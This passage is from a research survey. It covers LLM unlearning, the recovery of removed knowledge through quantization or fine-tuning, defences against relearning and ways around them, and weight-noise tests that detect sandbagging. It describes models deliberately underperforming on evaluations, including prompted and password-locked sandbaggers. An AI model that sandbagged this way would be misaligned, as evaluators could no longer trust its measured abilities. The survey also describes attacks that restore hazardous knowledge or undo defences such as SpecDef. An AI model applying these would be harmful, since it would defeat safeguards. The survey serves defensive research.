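Zhang and colleagues blame low learning rates, which developers use to protect a model's other abilities but which leave the weights close to where they started. Their remedy, SURE, raises the learning rate but updates only the parts of the network most relevant to the forget set. With NPO and a retain loss, it cut the 4-bit score on the novels from 66.0 to zero, but the score on retained material also fell, from 53.2 to 43.2. When SURE was used with gradient ascent, the model scored close to zero on tests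 of truthfulness and factual knowledge. SURE was also very sensitive to its settings.

### Why small changes usually survive

Low learning rates don't fully explain the effect, because small changes spread over many weights should mostly survive rounding. Suppose unlearning adds 0.0001 to each of 10,000 weights, adjacent 4-bit values are 0.01 apart, and the weights are evenly spread between rounding boundaries. Only about 100 weights cross a boundary, but each of them moves by 0.01. The rounding errors in individual weights tend to cancel out, so the total change is still about 1, as it was before rounding.

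Yuan and Yuan (2026), in *BFloat16 Writeback Freezing Makes LLM Unlearning Fragile to Wide-Gap Four-Bit Quantization*, traced the failure to the training program that Zhang and colleagues used. That program stored the weights in bf16 after every step, so 83% of them never changed. Of those that did, 99% were smaller than about 0.004, where bf16 numbers are closest together. Some 4-bit formats represent all weights near zero with only a few, nearly equal values. Most of the changes were therefore to weights that those formats record in the least detail, and the errors no longer cancelled out.

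To test this, Yuan and Yuan changed only how the program rounded its updates. Stochastic rounding chooses randomly between the two nearest values, with the closer one more likely. If those values are 0.000061 apart, an update of 0.00001 moves the weight about one time in six, so the total change is right on average. They ran NPO with a retain loss on Llama-2-7B three times with each kind of rounding. Stochastic rounding moved 92% of the weights, compared with 17% under ordinary rounding. After conversion to FP4, a common 4-bit format, the news score was 0.09 with stochastic rounding and 30.2 with ordinary rounding.

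Both sets of models had scored zero before quantization, so the stochastic ones might have been changed too much to recover. Yuan and Yuan therefore repeated the comparison with models from earlier in training, which still scored about 9 to 11. Quantization raised the score by 24.9 points with ordinary rounding and by 2.1 with stochastic rounding. The stochastic models had also changed more overall, which probably explains part of the difference. But in a separate experiment with a 1-billion-weight model trained entirely in fp32, confining the changes to the weights nearest zero was enough to cause a rebound of 26.2 points, while confining them to the same number of random weights caused none.

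The choice of 4-bit method also matters. Zhang and colleagues found similar recovery with GPTQ and AWQ, which use sample text to limit rounding errors, but did not report how many weights shared each scale. In a single run, Yuan and Yuan found that GPTQ raised the score by 10.1 points when each whole row of weights shared one scale, but by only 2.1 points when each group of 128 weights did.

Five of the seven public unlearning programs that Yuan and Yuan audited store weights in bf16 by default on a single GPU. One of them switches to fp32 on several GPUs, so the same experiment could give different results on different machines. Better rounding can make unlearning too strong at the same learning rate, so it is not a complete fix. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, gradient difference cut the retain score to 26% with stochastic rounding, compared with 86% under ordinary rounding.

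Tests on WMDP show less sign of this problem. Yuan and Yuan's unlearned Zephyr-7B scored 34.0% on cybersecurity before quantization and 33.4% after. About 80% of the weights in the edited layers were small enough for bf16 to record typical updates, so fewer weights froze. *KUDA* (2026), which describes another unlearning method, also found no consistent recovery on WMDP at 8 or 4 bits. The strongest evidence of recovery through rounding comes from models reciting text they had learned by fine-tuning, and it may not apply equally to hazardous knowledge from pretraining.

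### Unlearning designed to survive quantization

Most proposed defences try to make the weight changes large enough to cross rounding boundaries. Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. LoRA allows higher learning rates, and the developer merges the added weights into the model before rounding. For NPO on the novels, LoRA raised the 4-bit score on retained material from 50.2 to 58.1.

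Their results give less support to the claim that LoRA stops forgotten text from returning, because little of it returned without LoRA. Gradient ascent with a retain loss scored zero on reciting the novels both before and after rounding to 4 bits. Zhang and colleagues had seen the score for the same combination rise to 17.9 after rounding.

Khan and Sohel (2026), in *DurableUn*, reported that simulated 4-bit rounding raised forget-set accuracy from 2.8% to 26.2% in LoRA models unlearned with gradient ascent. But when they merged the LoRA weights into the base model and used NF4, a real 4-bit format, forget-set accuracy fell from 7.0% to 1.4%. Their own unlearning method resisted the simulated rounding, but it reduced accuracy on the retain set to about 4.5%, so the model had also lost nearly everything it was meant to keep.

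Lang and colleagues changed the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. With NPO on MUSE, forgetting survived 4-bit GPTQ better with 1-bit Adam, which keeps only the sign of each update, than with ordinary Adam. They think cruder updates lead to solutions that are harder to disturb. Another possibility is that, if training stores the weights in bf16, rounding is less likely to erase updates of a fixed size.

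In *QUAIL*, Mishra and Mehreen (2026) train the model until its output scores on forget-set examples differ from the original's by at least half a quantization step. This preserved forgetting at 4 bits in their tests, although a difference in outputs does not guarantee that any particular weight rounds to a new value. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) directly measures the share of edited weights that have a different value after rounding.

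Some newer unlearning methods hold up fairly well under quantization, though not completely. In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), quantization to 4 bits raised the score for reciting news articles by 4.7 points to 5.8, still well below the 20.1 scored by a retrained model at the same precision. *TULIP* (2026) describes a method that withstood 8-bit quantization but weakened at 4 bits.

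### Rounding can also undo recovery

Proud and Fram studied the more ordinary conversion from fp32 to bf16 while removing Perl from Qwen3-8B with gradient ascent and SimNPO, a variant of NPO. They compared the fp32 model in training with the bf16 copies they saved. The likelihood of correct Perl solutions had dropped 2.3 to 7.2 times less in the saved copies than in the training model. They ran each method only once, and the saved copies also did their calculations in lower precision, so rounding the weights may not explain the whole difference. A follow-up with four methods was inconclusive.

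The effect was clearer when they tried to restore Perl. They started from a model unlearned with a single-layer edit and fine-tuned it in fp32 with 20 combinations of learning rate and number of examples, three times each. They then ran each model in fp32 and bf16 on 75 programming problems and calculated

share of recovery lost = 1 − (gain in bf16 / gain in fp32)

With eight examples and a learning rate of 0.000001, the gentlest setting, the model lost 82% of its recovery when its weights were rounded, with a wide margin of error from 51% to 107%. At learning rates of 0.00001 and above, the models that had clearly recovered kept almost all of their gain. The size of the weight changes may explain the difference. Ten steps in the same direction move a weight by roughly 0.00001 at the lower learning rate and 0.0001 at the higher one. For the weight of 0.0123 in the earlier example, only the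 larger change survives rounding.

Across the 13 settings with measurable recovery in every run, conversion generally reversed more of the recovery when it erased a larger share of the weight changes. But that share alone does not reliably predict how much a model's behavior will change. Proud and Fram also fine-tuned eight versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with LoRA to stop refusing requests. Conversion to bf16 erased 37% to 41% of the intended weight changes, yet out of 200 harmful requests, each model complied with at most 8 fewer or 4 more than before. The erased changes were small relative to their weights, so the remaining ones probably produced most of the fine-tuning's effect.

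### Testing the model that people will run

Since weight changes alone do not predict behaviour, developers need to test a model at the precision people will run it at. For an open-weight model this means testing several precisions, because users choose their own. *Open-MMUnlearning* treats each rounding method as a separate test and records the group size, the sample text and the number format used for calculations. Developers should also convert the original model in the same way, as well as a retrained one if it exists. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, a model that had never seen the news articles still scored 18.5 at 4 bits, so a score near that level would not show that forgotten text had returned.

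A model that passes a test of forgetting at every precision may still hold the knowledge. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that recovery of private information depended far more on how testers generated text from the model than on quantization.

Rounding also does not protect an unlearned model from fine-tuning, even though it cancelled most of the recovery from the gentlest training. Someone who has the weights can keep the fine-tuned model in fp32, which avoids the rounding, and the recovery from somewhat stronger training survived conversion anyway. Rounding is mainly a problem for testers. If they fine-tune gently and score only the saved bf16 copy, they may conclude that knowledge is gone when the conversion has only erased its recovery.

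## Making removal last under further training

Most unlearning methods score a model only at its current weights. NPO, for example, trains until the model no longer produces the forgotten answers, but its loss does not depend on how the model would behave if its weights changed slightly. Newer methods include such changes in the training objective or try to slow later fine-tuning.

### Training against the worst small change

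Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, build a simulated relearning step into unlearning. With forget loss ℓ_f, retain loss ℓ_r and a change δ to the weights, they solve

min over θ of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of ℓ_f(θ + δ) ] + λ × ℓ_r(θ)

where the outer minimum covers both terms. The inner maximum finds the change of length ρ or less that undoes the most forgetting. Training then adjusts θ so that the forget loss stays low even after that change. The technique is called sharpness-aware minimisation, or SAM, and researchers first used it to help models perform well on new data.

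Over a very short distance the loss is almost a straight line, so the worst change points along the gradient g of the forget loss:

δ* = ρ × g / ‖g‖

Putting this back into the objective gives

ℓ_f(θ + δ*) ≈ ℓ_f(θ) + ρ‖g‖

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) penalizes steepness. It moves the model to weights where the forget loss is low and nearly flat, so a small step in any direction changes the loss little. Fan and colleagues set the step size, ρ, to 0.01. A value of 0.001 gave little protection, and 0.1 interfered with forgetting. Noise of σ = 0.001 moves an 8-billion-weight model much farther, a distance of about 89, but SAM takes its step in the most damaging direction.

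They also tried replacing the worst-case step with weight noise, training on the forget loss averaged over random Gaussian changes to the weights. By the curvature formula for small noise, this adds about (σ²/2) × tr(H) to the forget loss, so it penalises total curvature, whereas the worst-case step penalises steepness.

To test these methods, they removed hazardous biology knowledge from Zephyr-7B and then fine-tuned it on a few samples from the forget set. They averaged the results over five random draws of these samples and reported unlearning effectiveness, which is one minus accuracy on WMDP biology. The table gives the corresponding accuracy in percent.

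| Method | MMLU | WMDP biology after unlearning | After 20 samples | After 60 samples | After 20 samples, three passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 44 | 26 | 43 | 63 | 63 |
| NPO with weight noise | 41 | 26 | 35 | 59 | 58 |
| NPO with SAM | 42 | 26 | 30 | 55 | 41 |

The original model scored about 64%, so plain NPO lost nearly all its effect after relearning on 60 samples. With SAM, the model still regained about three-quarters of what it had lost. SAM helped more when the relearning repeated the same 20 samples, and it also slowed recovery when the model was trained on unrelated text such as news articles and mathematics problems. Weight noise helped less, probably because a random change rarely matches the direction in which fine-tuning moves the weights.

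All three models also lost a lot of general knowledge compared with the Zephyr-7B model before unlearning, which scores about 58% on MMLU. NPO caused most of that loss, and SAM added only 2 points to it.

### Simulating a whole fine-tuning run

SAM prepares a model for one short step, but fine-tuning takes many. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Tamirisa and colleagues had already proposed a method called TAR that simulates longer attacks during training. It uses meta-learning, which trains a model according to how it will behave after further training. In simplified form, the objective is

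average over simulated attacks A of ℓ_f(A(θ)) + λ × ℓ_r(θ)

where A(θ) is the model's weights after several steps of simulated fine-tuning. The developer is looking for starting weights from which those attacks fail.

TAR takes a lot of compute because each update requires running simulated attacks first. It also prepares the model only for attacks similar to those. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their experiments because it was compute-intensive and delicate. They cite two earlier evaluations in which it resisted fine-tuning poorly and made the model less fluent and less capable on unrelated tasks.

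### Making later training slow

A developer can also try to make fine-tuning inefficient. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) analyses defences by their effect on the convergence rate, meaning how quickly training reaches a given loss. The main quantity is L, the largest curvature of the loss in any direction. Plain gradient descent is stable only when the learning rate is below about 2/L, so if L is very large, the learning rate must be very small and training takes many more steps.

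Rescaling a model's weights can raise L without changing what the model does. Suppose part of a model multiplies its input by two weights, a = 1 and b = 2. Changing them to a = 0.001 and b = 2,000 gives the same output. But adding 0.001 to a now doubles the output, whereas before it changed the output by only 0.1%. With a squared-error loss, the curvature along a is proportional to b², so it is now a million times larger, and the highest stable learning rate is a million times smaller.

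Rosati and colleagues' method, SpecDef, does this to whole layers. A layer's singular values are the factors by which it stretches its input in different directions. SpecDef multiplies the largest ones by a number α and inserts another layer that cancels the effect. Rosati and colleagues applied it to a Llama model from which an unlearning method called ELM had removed biology knowledge. With α = 10,000, fine-tuning broke down at all five learning rates they tried, usually within the first 10 steps. MMLU scores barely changed. However, SpecDef also obstructs harmless fine-tuning, one of the main reasons people use open-weight models.

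They then prove that someone who understands the defence can undo it. Under standard assumptions about the other parts of a network, only the weight matrices can raise the curvature without limit. If M is the largest singular value in the defended model, an attacker can reduce it to

M^(1/k)

by making the model about k times larger. With M = 1,000,000, tripling the size brings the largest value down to 100. If the developer raises M to a billion, a model five times the original size brings it to about 63. The developer has to multiply M again and again to make the attacker's cost rise by a fixed amount.

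In a test on a model with 360 million weights, undoing SpecDef took about four times as many weights when α was 100,000 and ten times as many when α was 10 million. At the higher value, memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes, which an ordinary gaming graphics card can handle. A larger model would need much more memory, but the amount would grow only in proportion to the model's size.

The proof applies to defences that slow optimisation but not to removing information, because a model that lacks the knowledge has to be taught it however well the optimisation works.

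Their analysis also points to a weakness in SAM. SAM flattens the loss, which allows a higher learning rate, so an attacker may be able to make up for smaller gradients by taking larger steps. A relearning test at a single low learning rate would not detect this.

### What happened when the learning rate varied

Rosati and colleagues tested nine unlearned or otherwise protected versions of the 8-billion-weight Llama 3, along with one of O'Brien and colleagues' data-filtered models. They divided the WMDP biology questions into 1,020 for training and 255 for testing. They fine-tuned all of each model's weights for up to three passes through the training questions, or 510 steps of six questions each. A run stopped early if the model scored above 60% on the test questions or became much worse at predicting ordinary text. They ran each setting with three random seeds.

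The table gives the average number of steps, with final accuracy in brackets, for some of the models at three of the five learning rates.

| Model | Accuracy before | Learning rate 0.000001 | 0.00001 | 0.00003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 48% | 93 (61%) | 20 (63%) | 10 (61%) |
| RMU | 26% | 510 (56%) | 30 (63%) | 23 (65%) |
| RepNoise | 33% | 510 (47%) | 30 (63%) | 33 (65%) |
| NPO | 28% | 510 (51%) | 40 (62%) | 46 (63%) |
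| NPO with SAM | 28% | 510 (46%) | 43 (63%) | 63 (65%) |
| TAR | 29% | 510 (31%) | 66 (64%) | 66 (62%) |
| Data-filtered model | 41% | – | 510 (48%) | 126 (62%) |

None of the nine protected Llama models withstood the test once the learning rate was high enough. The clearest example is TAR, whose score rose by only 2 points in 510 steps at the lowest rate, so a tester who stopped there would have called it robust. At ten times that rate, its score passed 60% after 66 steps. SAM gave NPO a 5-point advantage at the lowest rate, but at 0.00001 it delayed recovery by only about three steps.

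These results reflect how much training a model needs to reach a given score more than how much hidden knowledge it has. The original Llama also had to improve by 12 points to pass 60%, so it must have learned something from the training questions, either biology or how to answer this test. Deeb and Roger had found that many WMDP questions overlap, and Rosati and colleagues did not remove the duplicates. The fairest comparison is therefore with the original model, which needed 20 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001. The slowest of the protected Llama models needed 70, so unlearning slowed its recovery by about 50 steps, which adds very little to an attacker's work.

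### Immunization

*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) reports a later result that looks much better for the defender. Its method, BECON, is a form of immunization, which means preparing a model before release so that it is hard to fine-tune for an unwanted purpose but still easy to fine-tune for others.

Earlier work on immunization tried to increase the condition number κ, here the sharpest curvature of the harmful loss divided by the gentlest. For a simple bowl-shaped loss, one standard result guarantees that the squared distance to the best weights shrinks at each step by a factor of at least

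1 − 1/κ

With κ = 100, this guarantees that about 37% or less of the squared distance remains after 100 steps. With κ = 10,000, it guarantees only that about 99% or less remains, though actual training may be much faster. Nguyen and colleagues show that progress also depends on the size of the gradients. If the harmful loss is still steep at the released weights, the first few steps can reduce it a great deal whatever the value of κ.

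BECON therefore adds a second term that penalises how much one small fine-tuning step would reduce the harmful loss. For a step of length ρ, this reduction is about ρ‖g‖, where g is now the gradient of the harmful loss. SAM's penalty has the same form. BECON differs mainly in that it also stretches the range of curvatures and gives more weight to the harmful examples that a step would affect most.

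Nguyen and colleagues added these terms to NPO and unlearned biology from Zephyr-7B. Plain NPO and NPO with BECON both started with an unlearning effectiveness (the fraction of WMDP questions answered incorrectly) of 0.74. After relearning on 60 forget-set samples, plain NPO fell to 0.37 and NPO with BECON to 0.64. Fan and colleagues had reported 0.45 for SAM with the same number of samples, but the comparison is approximate because plain NPO scored differently in the two papers' three-pass tests.

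The BECON result is consistent with the tests on Llama, because the relearning budgets were very different. Nguyen and colleagues used one learning rate, 0.00001, and updated the weights after every four samples, so 60 samples gave 15 updates per pass. Rosati and colleagues allowed 510 updates at each of five learning rates and trained on questions from the test's own collection. In their test at a learning rate of 0.00001, even plain NPO took about 40 updates to pass 60%. BECON slows the start of relearning, but 15 updates are too few to show how long the protection lasts.

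Another of Nguyen and colleagues' experiments suggests that it would fade. They immunized Llama-2-7B against training on harmful requests and answers, then varied the length of the attack. A classifier judged 1% of the model's answers harmful after 5 passes through the harmful data, 27% after 20 and 50% after 50. After 100 passes the share was 53%, close to TAR's 55% and RepNoise's 56%. Raising the learning rate from 0.00001 to 0.0001 also increased the share, from 1% to 48%. The experiment tested willingness to answer, not forgotten knowledge, so the results may not apply to WMDP. Nguyen and colleagues say that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning but does not prevent it.

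Those longer tests mostly used a single random seed, which can mislead. RepNoise appeared to beat BECON after 20 passes, with 16% harmful answers compared with BECON's 27%. In two further runs, RepNoise's rates were 44% and 37%, while BECON's stayed near 25%.

### Leaving the knowledge out

All these methods start with a model that has already learned the unwanted material. The alternative is to filter that material out of the pretraining data. O'Brien and colleagues did this to make the 6.9-billion-weight models that served as controls for relearning on Wikitext.

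Their filter used a list of technical terms that a language model had extracted from the 24,453 papers in WMDP's biology forget set. A simple text search flagged any document containing at least two of the terms. The strict filter removed every flagged document, which was about 8% of all documents in the main phase of pretraining and 9% in a shorter final phase. A milder version ran a small classifier on the flagged documents from the final phase and kept those classified as harmless, which lowered the share removed from that phase to 5%. Filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

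The unfiltered model scored 52.8% on WMDP biology, the strictly filtered one 39.9% and the mildly filtered one 41.2%. Both filtered models scored well above the 25% expected from guessing, and above most unlearned models. But when O'Brien and colleagues had the models rate each answer without seeing the other options, the filtered models fell to about chance. Filtering hardly reduced general knowledge, as the mildly filtered model scored 44.7% on MMLU and the unfiltered one 45.7%.

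O'Brien and colleagues then put the filtered models through a much longer relearning test than earlier defences had faced, fine-tuning them on the WMDP forget set for 10,000 steps, or about 305 million tokens, at a learning rate of 0.00002. They ran the test four times, twice on all the weights and twice with LoRA. The filtered models resisted relearning throughout and did better than versions of the unfiltered model protected by circuit breaking. They estimate that the test used more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the best defences applied after pretraining could withstand.

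Rosati and colleagues' 2026 retest makes that result look less secure. At a learning rate of 0.00003, the strictly filtered model passed 60% after only 126 steps. It was still the most resistant model apart from those with SpecDef. However, it is a different and weaker model than Llama 3, and its unfiltered counterpart did not go through the full test, so it is unclear how much of the delay came from filtering.

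The gap between 126 steps and 10,000 most likely comes from the training material. O'Brien and colleagues used research papers, while Rosati and colleagues used questions from WMDP, the same benchmark as the test. General practice at multiple-choice questions cannot explain the gain. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the mildly filtered model on almost 99,000 such questions about other subjects, its score on a harder subset of WMDP rose by only 2 points. The model trained on WMDP questions must have learned either biology or patterns peculiar to those questions, and the retest does not show which.

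### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues used another language model to help write 1,000 biology questions, each based on the abstract of a paper in the forget set. When the prompt included the abstract, the filtered models answered well. Although they had not learned the facts in training, they knew enough ordinary biology to understand the text.

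Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model largely prevented this, because it disrupts the model's processing of hazardous text wherever the text comes from. The combination also held up better when the prompt contained worked examples. But no model withstood fine-tuning and a helpful prompt together. Fine-tuning probably removed the circuit breaking, and the prompt then supplied the information that filtering had left out.

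How much this weakness matters depends on the information. O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a search tool can find a passage for the model, a person could find it too, so the model may add little. The weakness can also be useful to a company that keeps its weights private. It could give trusted researchers a version connected to a database of sensitive papers, and give everyone else the filtered model alone.

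Filtering also seems to work better for some targets than others. Models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate into harmful behaviour than models trained with it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with harmful requests.

### Why cost is the realistic goal

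A model could relearn a subject even after unlearning had removed every trace of it. The model would resemble one that had never seen the subject, and such a model can learn it from text just as the original did. Removal alone can therefore at most force an attacker to teach the subject from scratch. UNDO, at its strongest, only matched the filtered model's resistance. A defence like SpecDef can make relearning harder by obstructing the training itself, but the attacker can overcome that obstruction by using a larger model.

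Further fine-tuning requires data and computation, though little computation compared with pretraining. The 10,000-step test took about 17 hours on two high-end GPUs, and its 305 million tokens were less than 0.06% of the tokens used to train the model. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this is not a large amount in absolute terms. Anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning already has the equipment and skill to run thousands more.

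They expect good training data to be the greater obstacle. The WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to build, and they are only a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous information. Collecting the dangerous information itself would take rarer expertise, and people with that expertise may not need the model. This expectation is uncertain because no one has measured how the effort spent on such a dataset affects what a model learns from it.

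Raising the cost of restoring a removed capability still helps against people with little money or skill, and it can keep ordinary fine-tuning from accidentally removing safeguards. Rosati and colleagues do not expect it to stop a government developing weapons. Their tests also exclude attackers who can afford to train a model from scratch, since no change to a released model's weights would affect them.

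## Adding noise to the weights to detect withheld ability

A relearning test can teach a model the ability it is meant to measure. Random noise carries no information about the answers because it is drawn without reference to the questions. If adding noise to a model's weights greatly improves its test score, the model probably had the ability already. Tice and colleagues based a test for sandbagging on this idea, first published as a 2024 preprint and then revised for NeurIPS 2025.

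They expect noise to affect honest and sandbagging models differently. An honest model already shows its full ability, so noise should almost never raise its score by much. In a sandbagging model, something holds the ability back, and some draws of noise may break that restraint while leaving most of the ability intact. *Sandbag Detection through Model Impairment*, an earlier workshop abstract by Tice, Kreer and colleagues, suggested that deliberate underperformance may be less stable than the ability itself because it makes the model's task more complex.

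### Why a random step can raise a score

The approximation for small noise has a slope term and a curvature term. If g is the gradient of the loss on correct answers, a single draw of noise gives

change in loss ≈ zσ‖g‖ + (σ²/2) × tr(H)

where z is a random number from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation one. An honest, well-trained model is close to a minimum of this loss, so its gradient is short. The curvature term dominates, and most draws make the model worse.

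A sandbagging model gives correct answers a low probability, so its weights are usually far from a minimum of the loss on those answers. This is true even when a prompt causes the sandbagging and the weights are the same as the honest model's, because an instruction to fail in the prompt changes the loss.

Suppose the total curvature is 200,000, as in the earlier example, and the gradient has length 500 (also invented). For a fairly lucky draw with z = −1, noise of σ = 0.001 changes the loss by −0.5 + 0.1 = −0.4. The loss is lowest at σ = 0.0025, where the change is about −0.6. At σ = 0.005 the two terms cancel, and more noise than that makes the model worse than the original. A draw with z = +1 raises the loss at every noise level. The tester therefore has to try many draws and many noise levels.

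A steep slope doesn't prove that a model has hidden knowledge, because a model that never learned the subject isn't at a minimum of the loss either. A lucky step could lower its loss a little, for instance by making it favour a more common answer letter. But learning thousands of missing facts would take many coordinated changes to the weights, which random noise practically never produces. A large, genuine gain therefore means that the model already had the ability and a small disturbance was enough to release it.

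### The procedure and its results

The tester draws a random number for every weight, multiplies all of them by σ and runs the benchmark. The noise level σ goes from 0 to 0.01 in steps of 0.0001, with the same random numbers each time. Each draw therefore gives 100 noised scores, and five draws give 500. Tice and colleagues summarise them with the improvement ratio

φ = m / b

where m is the best score and b is the score without noise. A model that rises from 40% to 60% has a ratio of 1.5.

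They first tested models prompted to underperform, and also gave each model an honest prompt for comparison. They had to write separate sandbagging prompts for different models. The one for Microsoft's Phi-3 models said that the future of humanity depended on their getting most of the questions wrong.

The table shows improvement ratios from the preprint for WMDP and the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), a set of grade-school science questions. Questions in both benchmarks have four answer options.

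| Model | ARC, honest | ARC, sandbagging | WMDP, honest | WMDP, sandbagging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 1.03 | 1.97 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.07 | 2.44 | 1.05 | 2.48 |
| Phi-3-mini | 1.01 | 1.39 | 1.05 | 1.76 |
| Phi-3-small | 1.02 | 1.54 | 1.03 | 1.20 |
| Phi-3-medium | 1.03 | 10.29 | 1.05 | 2.58 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1.00 | 2.74 | 1.05 | 2.04 |

The sandbagging ratio was higher in every case. For the five smaller models, Tice and colleagues repeated each measurement five times, and the difference was statistically significant on ARC, WMDP and MMLU. They measured Llama-3.1-70B only once.

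The second setting was a password-locked model. The preprint reports a ratio of 2.74 for it on WMDP, from a single measurement. That figure matches Llama-3.1-70B's ratio on ARC to three decimal places, so one of the two may be a copying error. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), the UK AI Security Institute reproduced the result for prompted models using a more restricted kind of noise, then tried that noise on password-locked models.

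In the third setting, Tice and colleagues used Mistral Large, a model with about 120 billion weights, which underperformed without being instructed to. They report that adding noise brought out its full performance. Of the three settings, this is the closest to the case that worries evaluators most, in which a model deliberately underperforms without instruction.

### From a ratio to a classifier

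Tice and colleagues also trained a classifier to label a model as honest or sandbagging from its improvement ratio, using XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees. Because the ratio is its only input, the classifier does little more than apply a cut-off. In the preprint's training data, the average ratios were all below 1.08 for honest models and all above 1.17 for sandbagging models, so a cut-off of about 1.1 would separate them.

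The preprint tested the classifier on Llama-3.1-70B, on the password-locked model and on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. The classifier labelled every case correctly, but there were only nine. Four of them involved honest models, which is too few to show how often it raises false alarms.

If sandbagging is rare, even a low rate of false alarms could make most alarms false. Suppose 10 of 1,000 models are sandbagging, and a classifier flags all of them but also flags 4% of the honest ones (an invented rate). It would flag about 40 honest models, so roughly four in five flagged models would be honest.

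The classifier was also trained only on sandbagging that researchers induced, mostly with prompts. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that underperformance acquired during a model's main training might be harder to disrupt. In that case, the ratio would stay close to 1 and the classifier would label the model as honest. They also expect the method to work less well on difficult tests, because noise may disrupt complex skills as easily as it disrupts sandbagging.

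### Choosing the best of many scores

The improvement ratio uses the highest of 500 noised scores, so selection accounts for part of any increase. This effect was small in the honest models, whose ratios reached at most 1.07 although they were withholding no ability. *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?* (Gan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) found even less room for improvement in an honest Qwen3.5-4B, whose accuracy changed by less than a point under weight noise until the model suddenly collapsed.

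The problem may be worse for sandbagging models than for honest ones, however. Most of an honest model's answers stay the same under light noise, so its scores vary little. If noise makes a sandbagging model guess, its answers may change with every draw of noise. On a test of 100 four-option questions, the best of 500 independent guessers would score about 38%. If the model started at 25%, the ratio would be about 1.5 by chance alone.

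The real effect should be smaller than in this example, because scores from the same draw are closely related at neighbouring noise levels. It also shrinks as the test gets longer. On all 3,668 WMDP questions, the best of 500 guessers would score only about 27%. Tice and colleagues shortened the benchmarks to save computation, which makes selection more of a concern.

The tester can remove this problem by choosing the draw and noise level on one set of questions and reporting the score on another. Luck on the first set does not carry over to the second.

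### Starting below the guessing level

A ratio can also mislead when the score without noise is lower than guessing would give. Suppose a model deliberately scores 10% on a four-option test, and noise damages it so much that it answers at random. Its score rises to about 25%, a ratio of 2.5, although the noise restored no ability. If the test has 100 questions and the tester picks the best of 500 such runs, the score could reach 38%, a ratio of 3.8.

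Phi-3-medium's ratio of 10.3 on ARC means its baseline was below 10%, because its score after noise cannot exceed 100%. Tice and colleagues think this model followed the sandbagging prompt more closely than the others. Its best score could have been anything from 25%, if it started at 2.4%, to nearly 100%, if it started at 9.7%, so the ratio does not show whether the model was guessing or had recovered all of its ability.

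The same uncertainty affects the WMDP ratios. Guessing alone would explain Mistral-7B's 2.48 if the model had started at 10%, and Llama-3-8B's 1.18 if it had started at 21%. Tice and colleagues show the baselines only in graphs, so readers cannot tell from the ratios in their table which of these results reflect recovered knowledge. Guessing could not explain Mistral Large's result if noise restored its full performance, as they report. A free-response test such as GSM8K, which they named as a next step in the preprint, would avoid the problem because the model has to write out a number and a random guess is almost never right.

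If a model gives valid answers but scores far below chance, that is already evidence of sandbagging. Adding noise is therefore most useful when a model sandbags but keeps its score at or above chance.

Current models can score far below chance. When Gan and colleagues told Claude Opus 5 to perform at 20% of its ability, it got 1.2% of their multiple-choice questions right, compared with 96.8% without the instruction. Gemini 3.1 Pro also fell to 1.2%. If a model started at 1.2% and then guessed at random, the ratio of its new score to its original score would be about 21. Neither model matched the requested level accurately, and when asked for 60% of their ability, both still scored above 90%.

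Later experiments report the scores themselves, which the ratios don't show. In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) applied weight noise to four newer models that had been prompted to underperform. They tuned the noise on separate MMLU questions and averaged five runs, which avoids most of the selection problem. The table shows the models' WMDP scores in percent. The ratio here is the average score with noise divided by the score without it.

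| Model | Without noise | With noise | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-24B | 24.8 | 33.1 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 30.3 | 49.0 | 1.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 48.8 | 42.4 | 0.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 14.5 | 24.7 | 1.7 |

Llama-3.3-70B had the highest ratio, but its average noised score was no better than guessing. Qwen3-32B had a slightly lower ratio but clearly recovered some of its knowledge. The contrast is greater on ARC, where Llama's score rose from 6.5% to 30.3% (a ratio of 4.7) and Qwen's rose from 17.8% to 74.7% (a ratio of 4.2).

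Llama's five WMDP scores varied widely around their average, with a standard deviation of 17 points, so at least one must have been well above 25%. Some draws probably released the model's knowledge, while others only damaged it. This supports Tice and colleagues' decision to try several draws, but confirming the result of each draw requires an absolute score and a fresh set of questions.

### What the noise interrupts

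*Adding noise to a sandbagging model can reveal its true capabilities* describes a small independent replication, done as a student project for ARENA, an AI safety training programme. The project tested Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the first 350 questions of GSM8K, using ten draws of noise and five noise levels. The sandbagging model's score rose considerably with some draws but not with others.

The model usually sandbagged by skipping its written reasoning and answering immediately. Noised versions that worked through the problem more often were also more accurate. In these cases, noise seems to have interrupted the habit of skipping the work, so the model could use ordinary arithmetic. The questions were free-response, so guessing could not have raised its accuracy much.

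Sometimes a small amount of noise lowered the sandbagging model's score, but a larger amount of the same noise raised it. The slope of the loss alone cannot explain this, since a longer step in the same direction should then lower the score further. The loss may curve downwards in that direction, or the noise may have to pass a threshold before the model starts reasoning again. Either way, a tester who stops after the first decline could miss the recovery.

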